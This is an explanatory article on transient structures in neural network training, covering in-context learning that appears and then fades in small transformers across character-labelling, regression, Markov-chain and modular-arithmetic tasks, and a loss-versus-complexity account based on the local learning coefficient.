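# Transient structures that form and then dissolve during neural network training

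## What it means for a network to learn something and then drop it

A transient structure is a behaviour or internal mechanism that a neural network acquires during training and later loses or stops using. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases that different groups had reported in small language models, random sequence prediction and modular arithmetic. The best-studied case is in-context learning, the ability to predict from examples in the input while the network's weights stay fixed. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that when transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, were trained, this ability appeared and then faded while performance on the training task kept improving.

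### Loss, minima, saddles and plateaus

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, on average, over the training data. If the output is a quantity, the loss is usually the squared error; if it is a label, the loss grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight, and training as a walk downhill guided only by the local slope.

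At some points the slope of the loss is zero. If the loss rises in every direction from such a point, the point is a local minimum, and training stays there. If it rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with the surface 5x² − y², which has a saddle at x = 0, y = 0. Suppose training starts at x = 1, y = 0.001 with a step size of 0.05. Each step then halves x and multiplies y by 1.1. Within ten steps the loss drops from 5 to almost zero. It then enters a long flat stretch, called a plateau, and after 48 steps it is still less than 0.01 below zero. By step 73 it has passed −1 and is falling fast. Anyone who stopped at step 40 would have mistaken the saddle for a minimum.

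Dauphin and colleagues argue that this mistake is easy to make with real networks, because saddles vastly outnumber poor minima when there are many weights. A flat point at high loss is a minimum only if the surface curves upward in every one of thousands of directions. Their argument starts from random surfaces, but measurements on small image-classifying networks broadly agreed with it. A network can also keep learning while its loss is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that small transformers on a plateau often already had a partial solution, and that their attention patterns were improving before the loss suddenly dropped.

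### Attention heads and induction heads

A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the heads in a layer as working in parallel, each adding its output to a common sum. Two heads can therefore push the same prediction in opposite directions, and the stronger push decides the output.

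*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which two heads working together can continue with "sat". A head in an early layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" now contains the information that it follows "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for positions that follow "cat", finds "sat", and raises its probability as the next token. The induction head works for any pair of tokens, even nonsensical ones, and Olsson and colleagues identify such heads by running networks on repeated strings of random tokens. A single layer would not be enough, because without the early copying step nothing at the position of "sat" connects it with "cat".

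An induction head is an ordinary attention head that acquires its behavior through standard training, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). The model in that paper has only two layers, with one head in each. Further training can change the head's weights again.

### Telling in-context from in-weights learning

Singh and colleagues built their 2023 training data from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labelled drawings, then a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and every character kept its label throughout training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reduced the context to two labelled drawings, which makes a simpler example.

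Suppose ψ always has the label 24 and ж always has 25. The input is "ψ 24, ж 25, ψ", and the correct output is 24. In-context learning produces this output as an induction head does, by finding the earlier ψ and copying the label that followed it. In-weights learning doesn't need the context, because it uses an association between ψ and 24 stored in the network's weights during training. The 2025 experiments also found a hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning, which uses the stored association but works only if 24 appears somewhere in the input.

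On training inputs all three strategies give the same answer. The researchers therefore altered the inputs until the answers came apart.

| Input | In-context | In-weights | Context-constrained in-weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ 24, ж 25, ψ (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ψ 0, ж 1, ψ | 0 | no help | no help |
| two other characters with their usual labels, then ψ | no help | 24 | no help |
| ж 24, another character with some other label, then ψ | no help | 24 | 24 |
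| ψ 25, ж 24, ψ ("Flip" test) | 25 | 24 | 24 |

When the experimenters assign the labels 0 and 1 at random for each input, recall is useless and a network without in-context learning scores 50 per cent. The Flip test is the most direct because the two strategies give different answers. A score of 1 means the network follows the context, and a score of 0 means it follows its stored associations.

The training loss comes only from inputs like those in the first row, where the columns agree, so two networks with quite different mechanisms can have the same loss. The strategies' losses may still differ slightly, since a network outputs probabilities and the loss keeps shrinking as the right label's probability approaches 1. But nobody can tell from a smaller loss alone which mechanism brought the improvement. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers who watch only the loss could therefore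 train a useful ability away without noticing.

The tests use inputs unlike any in training, so a low score may mean that the strategy is missing or only that the unfamiliar input disrupts it. They can also miss a strategy that nobody thought to test for. In the 2023 experiments, the score for in-weights learning rose very slowly even though the network was labelling its training inputs perfectly. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar form of the test inputs. In the 2025 experiments, which used a smaller network, pure in-weights learning barely rose above chance and the hybrid took over, so part of the reason may be that the 2023 test measured a strategy other than the one that was emerging.

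The other much-studied setting uses numbers instead of characters. Each input lists pairs (x, y), where y follows from x by a hidden linear rule plus some noise, and the network has to predict y for a new x. The training data use only M such rules, or tasks, and M is called the task diversity. A network can act as a generalising predictor, which fits a rule to the pairs from scratch and works about equally well for familiar and unfamiliar rules. It can also act as a memorising predictor, which works out which of the M known rules the pairs resemble and is more accurate on the training tasks but less accurate on others. The error on tasks absent from training distinguishes the two. The usual sign of transience is that this novel-task error falls and then rises. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, plot this curve below a training-task error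 curve that only falls.

### Vanished, dismantled or outweighed

When a score on one of these tests rises and then falls, a behaviour has disappeared, but the score doesn't show what happened inside the network. Training may have dismantled the mechanism, so that the weights that implemented it now do something else. Or the mechanism may still be there, but another one outweighs it in the sum that decides the output, or its parts are now used in a different strategy. Papers use "transient" for all of these cases.

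Finding out which has happened requires intervening on the weights. Singh and colleagues did this in their 2025 network by replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the network) with the second layer from the end of training. Except during the initial flat stretch of training, the grafted networks behaved much like the originals, so the second layer had hardly changed while in-context learning gave way to the hybrid. The main change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Training therefore removed the behaviour and half of the mechanism behind it, but the induction heads remained in the second layer and the hybrid strategy used them.

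*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives a clearer case of outweighing. It studies language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". For a while early in training, the models favour "John" because certain heads copy the repeated name, and a head that suppresses it becomes active only later. The temporary behaviour here is an error rather than a skill, but it has the same relation to the loss, which falls steadily on ordinary text throughout this period.

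A mechanism that is still present but outweighed might resurface if whatever outweighs it were weakened, whereas a dismantled one would have to form again.

### Why it appears, and why it leaves

Gradient descent follows only the slope of the training loss, so it is puzzling that a network would learn a solution it later drops, and that it would drop a solution that already works.

How hard it is to explain why a network learns something, and why it later drops it, depends on the task. In the regression setting, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so it is not very surprising that the network drops the generalising predictor. It is harder to explain why the network learns the generalising predictor in the first place. Turnbull and Simon call this paradoxical, since the ideal answer to the training objective treats every new input as an instance of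 some task already seen. With the handwritten characters, it is also puzzling that the network drops what it learned. Every training input contains a match for the final drawing, so in-context learning is enough to do the task, and nothing obvious pushes the network to abandon it. Singh and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that attention can never match perfectly, because it always spreads a little weight over the wrong positions, and that recall therefore does slightly better in the long run.

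When a network learns a general solution and later replaces it with memorisation, explaining one step tends to make the other harder to explain. Carroll and colleagues point out that if memorisation takes over because it has lower loss, this doesn't explain why the less accurate general solution appears first, and that if the general solution appears first because training favours simplicity, this doesn't explain why that preference fails to last. The replacement runs in the opposite direction in grokking, where a network first memorises its training answers and only much later switches to a general rule, so networks don't always learn the general solution before memorising.

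### Simple before complex

The appeal to simplicity rests on a broader claim that networks learn simple structure before complex structure. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022; SGD is gradient descent with the slope estimated from small random batches) describes this as learning simple functions first and adding complexity only as far as the data require. Its own version of the claim is that the simplest statistics of the inputs affect the network first. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, instead measure simplicity by the number of units, such as neurons or attention heads. A wide network lingers near a saddle where it computes only what a network with one unit could, then escapes and settles near another saddle where it computes what two units could.

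A structure that vanishes is hard to reconcile with this picture, in which complexity accumulates. The network may replace a simple solution with a complex one, in which case it still learns the simpler solution first but doesn't keep it. Or it may keep what it has and add to it, so that the earlier behaviour no longer shows up in tests. It is also unclear whether the solution that disappears is the simpler one. In-context learning on the characters takes one rule, while recall takes thousands of stored labels. But the early solution is more complex if complexity is measured in layers, since Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in networks with at least two attention layers, and Singh and colleagues got a one-layer network to learn the hybrid that replaces them.

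Existing explanations fall into three families. Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades off a solution's loss against its complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient, and that the balance shifts over time from the simple solution to the accurate one. In the second family, separate circuits develop at different speeds inside one network, and the faster one dominates until a slower one displaces it. This family includes the 2025 work on characters and *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses a simplified model with a gate that selects between an in-context and an in-weights predictor. In the third, Turnbull and Simon propose that the network learns a single solution, the memorising one, piece by piece, and that the generalising behaviour is roughly what that solution looks like before it is finished.

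## Transient solutions in small transformers

An explanation of transience must fit experiments on four kinds of artificial data: labelled characters, linear regression, Markov chains and modular arithmetic. The networks are small. Because the experimenters wrote the rules that generate the data, they know exactly which tasks a network has seen. For regression and Markov chains, they can also calculate what a perfect memoriser or a perfect generaliser would answer.

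### Labelled characters

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on rows of labelled characters. They found that in-context learning appears when the characters in an input come in clusters, a property called burstiness. They stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context accuracy peaked. In 2023 Singh and colleagues kept the same settings and trained for up to 50 million steps.

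The data contained 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. Every input included a drawing to be labelled, three drawings of the same character, and three of a second character, so the network couldn't succeed by picking the most common label. The transformer had 12 layers, and a small image network, trained along with it, turned each drawing into a list of 64 numbers.

In-context accuracy rose early in training, peaked, and then declined slowly over the rest of the run. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights learning test rose slowly. The pattern was the same in two runs from different random starting points.

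In-context learning had already faded in some runs of the 2022 study, but some inputs in those runs contained no match for the final drawing. In-context learning can't label such inputs, so it isn't surprising that the network went on to store the labels. The new finding in 2023 was that in-context learning faded even when every input contained a match.

The network was also not training repeatedly on the same inputs. At 32 inputs per step, 50 million steps cover 1.6 billion inputs, out of about 2 × 10²⁷ possible ones. But there were only 32,000 individual drawings, so each one appeared about 450,000 times over a full run, which gave the network ample opportunity to memorise its label.

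Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and in-context accuracy declined at about the same rate at every depth. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent tokens. They took these from four sizes of the LLaMA language model and grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. In-context learning was more fragile with the embeddings, and from one random starting point it never appeared. Whenever it did appear, it peaked lower and faded sooner than with the drawings. The embedding dataset was half the size of the drawing dataset, which may explain the difference.

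A stricter test showed that the early solution was incomplete. In some shorter runs, which used an image network with fixed weights, Singh and colleagues applied the Flip test, in which the labels in the context contradict the usual ones. Networks trained on 1,600 characters never scored above 0.5, so even at their best they followed the context less than half the time. With 12,800 characters, made by rotating and mirroring the originals, the score rose above 0.5 and then fell, while the score on the standard in-context test did not decline over the same period. A network can therefore begin to rely less on its context well before its score on the standard test falls.

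### Two predictors for linear regression

In the regression setting, researchers can write both the generalising and the memorising solution as formulas. A task is a list of numbers, w, usually eight. Each x is a list of the same length, and y is w·x (the matching entries multiplied and summed) plus random noise with variance σ². The experimenters draw the M training tasks from a bell-curve distribution. An input typically contains 16 pairs from one task, and the network predicts each y from the pairs before it.

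Both predictors use the earlier pairs to form an estimate ŵ of the hidden task, and then answer ŵ·x for the new x. The generalising predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X is a table with one row for each x seen so far, y is the list of corresponding answers, and I is the identity matrix. The formula fits a line to the data by least squares, except that the σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little evidence. The training tasks don't appear in the formula.

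The memorising predictor, dMMSE, takes a weighted average of the M training tasks:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the pairs seen so far, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. If a task fits the pairs badly, its weight soon drops to almost zero.

Ridge regression and the memorising predictor can give very different estimates even when the task is a single number. Suppose there are two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only pair so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The memorising predictor weights the two tasks by their squared errors, 0.25 and 2.25, which gives weights of about 0.98 and 0.02 and an estimate of 0.96. If the hidden task is w = 1, the memorising predictor is almost right after a single pair. If it is a new task with w = 0.5, more pairs will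 bring ridge regression closer to 0.5, while the memorising predictor settles on 1.

Ridge regression has the lowest possible average error when every input comes with a new task drawn from the bell curve, and dMMSE has the lowest when the task is always one of the M training tasks. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two predictors converge as M grows, because a large enough collection of tasks resembles the whole distribution. A network trained on many tasks therefore gains little from memorising them.

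Ridge and dMMSE both depend on the context, whereas a network that has memorised the labels in the character experiments can ignore the context. A regression network that switches from ridge to dMMSE is still, in a sense, learning from its input, but it can no longer handle new tasks.

### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on different numbers of tasks and compared its answers with those of a memorising predictor and ridge regression. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it did worse than the memorising predictor on the training tasks but far better on new ones, and with enough tasks it matched ridge regression.

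They then trained networks at a given M on more data from the same tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data favoured memorising and moved the network's answers away from ridge. Above the threshold, it moved them closer to ridge, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

The same paper contains an early record of transience. To check that the networks above the threshold weren't just undertrained, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller four-layer network, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for up to 2 million steps. Below the threshold, the network's answers first moved closer to those of ridge regression, then away from them as the network approached dMMSE. For M up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge increased roughly as M to the power 0.47, so it about doubled each time M quadrupled. Above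 the threshold, the answers only moved closer to ridge, even when training ran four times as long.

Raventós and colleagues used this pattern as evidence about the threshold. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) studied it directly in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* and called it forgetting. They trained eight-layer networks on between 2 and about a million tasks, for 500,000 steps each, and tracked the error on novel tasks. Networks trained on up to 8 tasks never generalised. Those trained on 16 to 64 tasks generalised somewhat and didn't forget. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the novel-task error fell until it equalled the error on training tasks and the network's answers agreed with ridge regression, but the error later rose. Networks trained on 4,096 or more tasks generalised and didn't forget.

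The forgetting in these runs was incomplete. Networks with 128 to 2,048 tasks ended training somewhere between ridge and dMMSE. The upper limit of 2,048 may also partly reflect when training stopped, because Raventós and colleagues found that extra data still pushed a network of the same size away from ridge at 16,384 tasks. Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting in more complicated families of functions, but they studied linear regression in detail because the effect was cleanest there.

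### Tracking networks between the two predictors

Carroll and colleagues studied this pattern, which they call transient ridge, in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They trained a separate copy for each of 24 values of M, from 1 to 32,768 plus an unlimited supply of tasks. Every copy started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps. The task sets were nested, so a network with 32 tasks had all the tasks of a network with 16, plus 16 more. Every network therefore trained on the first task in the list, and the researchers could compare them all on inputs from that task.

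The novel-task error depended on M as follows:

| Task diversity (M) | Novel-task error during training | Where the network ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | no real dip | dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | partial dip, then a rise | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards the error of ridge, then rises to that of dMMSE | dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | falls, then rises part of the way | between the two |
| 362 and above | falls and stays low | ridge |

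The networks with 182 and 256 tasks were the only ones whose training loss was still falling when training ended, though very slowly. Longer training might therefore have moved them past their intermediate position.

The low point came later as M increased, at about step 2,600 for 16 tasks, 9,200 for 64, 14,700 for 128 and 29,700 for 256. Equal numbers of steps are not equal amounts of training here, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps and was ten times as high at step 30,000 as at step 3,000. The order is still clear, and it agrees with what Raventós and colleagues found.

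The threshold of 362 tasks is far below the 16,384 or more that Raventós and colleagues reported for their eight-layer network. Carroll and colleagues used a shallower, wider network, halved the noise, and trained with larger batches for fewer steps, and they warn that some of the results are not directly comparable. Transience does not stop at the same number of tasks in every setup.

A rise in novel-task error shows only that the network's answers on unfamiliar tasks have got worse. To find out whether its behaviour on familiar tasks also changed, Carroll and colleagues used a method they call joint trajectory principal component analysis. They took 512 inputs generated from the one task that all the networks shared, and recorded each network's 16 predictions on every input at about 2,200 checkpoints. The 8,192 predictions from each checkpoint are the coordinates of a point, so each training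 run becomes a path through a space with 8,192 dimensions.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Carroll and colleagues applied it to the points from all the runs together and plotted the runs' paths along the two leading directions. The first direction mostly tracked training progress. The second separated ridge from dMMSE, although the analysis did not include either predictor. The researchers computed the two predictors' answers on the same inputs and added them to the plot afterwards.

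On this plot, networks trained on few tasks move directly towards dMMSE. As M increases, the paths bend further towards ridge before turning back to dMMSE, and above the threshold they go to ridge and stay there. The detour is therefore visible on inputs from a training task, where the two predictors differ mainly in their answers to the first few pairs, when there is little evidence about the task.

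The two directions together account for only 27.5 per cent of the variation in the networks' answers. The shape of the paths is also weaker evidence than it looks, because principal component analysis can produce smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues say they trust these turning points only because the novel-task error turns at the same moments. The paths also looked quite different when the team used only evenly spaced checkpoints and dropped the extra ones from early in training. The novel-task error is firmer evidence for transience, and the plot mainly adds that the networks changed on familiar tasks too.

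### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A ten-by-ten table of these probabilities completely describes a chain with ten states. In these experiments, each table is a task, and M is the number of tables in the training data. The network reads a sequence generated from one table and predicts the next state.

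A network can approach this in at least four ways. It can generalise, using only the sequence in front of it, or memorise, using the sequence to identify one of the M tables. In either case it can count how often each state occurs, or count which states follow which. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A C A:

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 1-Gen: A is most likely, as the commonest state so far | 2-Gen: B is most likely, as it followed A two times out of three |
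| Memorising | 1-Mem: find the stored table that best fits the mix of As, Bs and Cs, and look up its row for A | 2-Mem: find the stored table that best fits the observed moves, and look up its row for A |

2-Gen is the best strategy for new chains, and 2-Mem is the best for the training chains.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences drawn fresh at every step from a set of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains. With 128 chains, the error on both training chains and new ones dropped sharply at about 600 steps. Only the error on new chains then began to rise.

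Park and colleagues also measured how much each of the four strategies contributed. At every checkpoint, they found the weighted average of the four that best matched the network's predictions on sequences from the training chains only, and the match was nearly perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, and after about 1,000 steps it began to shift slowly to 2-Mem. When they applied the same weights to new chains, the blend reproduced the fall and rise of the network's error there. Because the weights were fitted to familiar sequences, the rise is unlikely to come merely from the test inputs being unfamiliar.

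The order of events isn't fixed. In a variant with 128 chains, where the network had to learn to represent positions in the sequence, 1-Mem dominated first and both pair-counting strategies appeared much later. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, 2-Gen appeared only when the number of chains was raised to 1,024. In these settings a network can memorise, at least crudely, before it generalises well.

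Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, mapped the four strategies against training time and the number of chains, M. They also used a two-layer transformer and ten states, and compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal version of each strategy. The map has one region, or phase, for each strategy, and the phases a network passes through depend on M.

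Early in training, the network used 1-Gen at essentially every M. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually on to 2-Mem, without ever learning 2-Gen. With more than 94, it switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, the better of the two generalising solutions, at a time that didn't depend on M. If M was below roughly 7,000, 2-Gen was temporary, and the network later drifted to 2-Mem and lost its ability to predict new chains. Above that, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep 2-Gen indefinitely.

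The two edges of the window have different kinds of evidence. Gibson and colleagues observed the lower edge directly. They trained 64 networks from different random starting points on the same 94 chains, and almost every network either learned 2-Gen early or still hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps. In regression, by contrast, the effect appeared gradually, with partial dips at 6 and 8 tasks.

The upper edge is an extrapolation, because a network whose loss is still falling slowly might memorise eventually. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the first appearance of 2-Gen until the training loss dropped below the best that 2-Gen can achieve, which is impossible without some memorising. This time grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − M)², so halving the gap between M and 7,000 made generalisation last about four times as long. The fitted curve becomes infinite at M = 7,000. A separate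 estimate, based on the share of chains that the network had memorised, agreed with this value.

Their map contains a second transient solution, 1-Gen, which works equally well on training chains and new ones, although not very well on either. Networks abandon it at every M. A network inside the window first replaces 1-Gen with a better general strategy, then replaces that with a specialised one. The error on new chains falls during the first switch, so someone who looked only for a fall followed by a rise would miss it. Gibson and colleagues also found that the network's attention patterns changed along with its predictions, and they traced a separate circuit for each phase.

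### Modular arithmetic

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) reported another case, a six-layer transformer that first got better at tasks it had never seen and then got worse. Each task is defined by a pair (a, b), and z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29, which gives 841 tasks in all. The network was trained on 256 of them and had to work out z for a new x and y from up to 31 earlier examples.

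Depth mattered here, unlike in the character experiments. A four-layer network trained on the same number of tasks could still solve new ones at the end of training. A two-layer network showed no transience either, but with 256 tasks it failed on new ones, so it had no ability to lose. He et al. attribute the fading to excess capacity in the deepest network. However, they compared only three depths, and the evidence for fading comes from a single value of M.

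The limits on M in the following table belong to the particular networks and training lengths in each study.

| Task | Early solution | Late solution | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling characters | In-context learning | In-weights learning, in later work a hybrid that still needs the label in the input | 1,600 characters, a match in every input, training well beyond 500,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) |
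| Linear regression, 8 layers | Ridge regression | Part of the way from ridge to dMMSE | M from 128 to 2,048 (Panwar and colleagues) |
| Linear regression, 2 layers | Ridge regression | dMMSE | M from 16 to 128, with partial effects at 6, 8, 182 and 256 (Carroll and colleagues) |
| Markov chains, 2 layers | 2-Gen, after a period of 1-Gen | 2-Mem | M from about 94 to an estimated 7,000 (Gibson and colleagues) |
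| Modular arithmetic | A method that also works on new tasks | Recognising one of the training tasks | M = 256 with six layers, but not with four or two (He and colleagues) |

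## The account from a tradeoff between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues take their idea of a shifting tradeoff between loss and complexity from singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. The shift follows from a theorem in the theory about Bayesian learning. As data accumulate, the influence of loss grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the influence of complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. Bayesian learning can therefore favor a simpler solution early on, even if its loss is higher, but with enough data it favors the solution with lower loss, even if the difference is slight.

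Earlier research on how training moves from simple to complex solutions defined complexity in different ways, and no one had shown which definition suits networks in general. Carroll and colleagues use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which applies to any network and also appears in Watanabe's theorem.

### Complexity as a volume

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures a network's complexity by how precisely its weights must be set for a solution to work. The number of weights is a poor measure, because many of them may have no effect. If the rest of the network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, for example, the weights that feed into that neuron can take any value.

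Take a solution w*, which is a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and choose a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies the right-hand side, but λ is still the exponent of ε.) If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings do almost as well as w* and the solution counts as simple. Lau and colleagues also express this in bits: each time the tolerance halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify the weights.

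In the regular case, the loss rises quadratically from its minimum in every direction. With two weights and the loss a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. With d weights, the disc becomes a d-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a degenerate example with the same number of weights, where the loss is a²b² and both a and b lie between −1 and 1. The loss is zero when either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the region around the cross has an area of about 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the disc. Tightening the tolerance to 0.000001 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the cross-shaped region by a factor of only about 7. The cross-shaped region's area is of order ε^(1/2)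 log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2, as if the model had only one weight.

Neural networks are more like the cross than the disc. The LLC cannot exceed d/2, and Carroll and colleagues describe it as an effective parameter count that accounts for such degeneracy. It depends on the data as well as the weights, because changing the data changes the shape of the loss around w*.

### Why the balance shifts

Bayesian learning gives a weight to every setting of the network's parameters instead of choosing one. The prior determines each setting's initial weight. After n samples, Bayesian learning multiplies each setting's weight by exp(−n × loss), where the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives each correct answer. Squared error is equivalent, apart from its scale and an added constant. The total weight of a region around a solution measures how strongly the data and the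 prior together support that solution, and the region's free energy is minus the logarithm of this total.

After n samples, settings whose loss exceeds that of the solution by much more than 1/n have lost almost all their weight. The settings that still matter lie within about 1/n of the solution's loss, and by the definition of the LLC their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Each of them has a weight of roughly exp(−nℓ), where ℓ is the solution's loss. The total is therefore about exp(−nℓ) × n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

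free energy = nℓ + λ log n + smaller terms

This argument is a sketch, but Watanabe proved the result under fairly general conditions. In the regular case, the complexity term is (d/2) log n, so each weight adds (1/2) log n.

Now compare a simple, less accurate solution u with a complex, more accurate solution v. The logarithm of the odds in favour of u is the free energy of v minus the free energy of u. If the smaller terms cancel, this is

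log-odds for the simple solution = (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) n

The complexity gap favours u and the loss gap favours v. The preference switches when n / log n equals the complexity gap divided by the loss gap. Suppose that the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 50:

| Samples (n) | Complexity term, 50 log n | Loss term, 0.01n | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 10 | 335 |
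| 10,000 | 461 | 100 | 361 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,000 | −424 |

The preference switches near n = 54,500. If the loss gap is half as large, it switches near n = 116,700, a little over twice as late. Doubling the LLC gap has the same effect, and with both changes the switch comes near n = 248,500. The switch is abrupt in this example. At 54,000 samples the odds are about 125 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 55,000 they are about 70 to 1 against it.

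If the two solutions have equal loss, the loss term vanishes and the one with the lower LLC gains more of the total weight as n grows. *Patterning*, a 2026 paper on using training data to shape a network's internal structure, relies on this case when it describes the LLC as determining which algorithm Bayesian learning favours among those with equal loss. Transience needs unequal losses, because otherwise the simple solution would never lose its advantage.

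The assumption that the smaller terms cancel matters most when n is small, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. The simple solution is supposed to be favored at that stage, so the formula is least reliable for that part of the account.

### Three predictions for linear regression

In the regression experiments, the simple solution is ridge regression and the complex one is the memorising predictor, dMMSE. Because dMMSE has to store all M training tasks, Carroll and colleagues expect its LLC to rise with M, while its advantage in loss shrinks. This leads to three predictions:

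| Task diversity (M) | Loss of dMMSE compared with ridge | LLC of dMMSE compared with ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Much lower | Straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | Towards ridge, then to dMMSE, with a later switch for larger M |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | To ridge, with no departure before training ends |

At low M, dMMSE has both lower loss and lower complexity, so there is no tradeoff and no reason for the network to approach another solution first. Transience requires both a tradeoff and enough training for the network to switch solutions. For values of M between these three cases, the preference is weaker, and Carroll and colleagues expect gradual changes, such as partial dips in novel-task error.

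The predictions concern only the order of events. Carroll and colleagues did not use measured values in the formula to calculate the step at which a network should leave ridge. The formula describes Bayesian learning from n samples, while their networks learned by gradient descent, and whether sample size can stand in for training time is a separate question. They suggest that gradient descent follows some similar, still undiscovered principle in which loss and the LLC are the main factors.

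The networks behaved as described in the last column. But Panwar and colleagues had already reported the rise and fall of ridge, so a later explanation could be expected to fit it. A better test is whether loss and the LLC vary with M as required in the two middle columns.

### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Ridge and dMMSE are formulas, so their losses are easy to calculate. Carroll and colleagues did this for each training distribution and found that the gap between the two losses shrank as M increased. Their trained networks had losses similar to those of the predictors they ended up imitating.

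The LLC is harder to check because it is defined for a particular setting of a network's weights, and a formula has no weights. No one can measure the volume V(ε) directly in a space with 2.65 million dimensions, so Lau and colleagues disturb the trained weights w* at random and see how much the loss rises. If w* is a simple solution, most small disturbances should raise the loss only a little.

The disturbances have to follow a particular distribution. A setting w appears with probability proportional to

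exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

The number β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ controls how strongly it favours settings close to w*. To draw samples, the computer starts at w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. The estimate is then

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

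If the region around w* where the loss is within ε of its minimum has volume proportional to ε^λ, the samples' extra loss averages λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For a single weight w with loss w², the average extra loss is 1/(2nβ). The estimate is therefore 1/2, which is the correct value for one regular weight.

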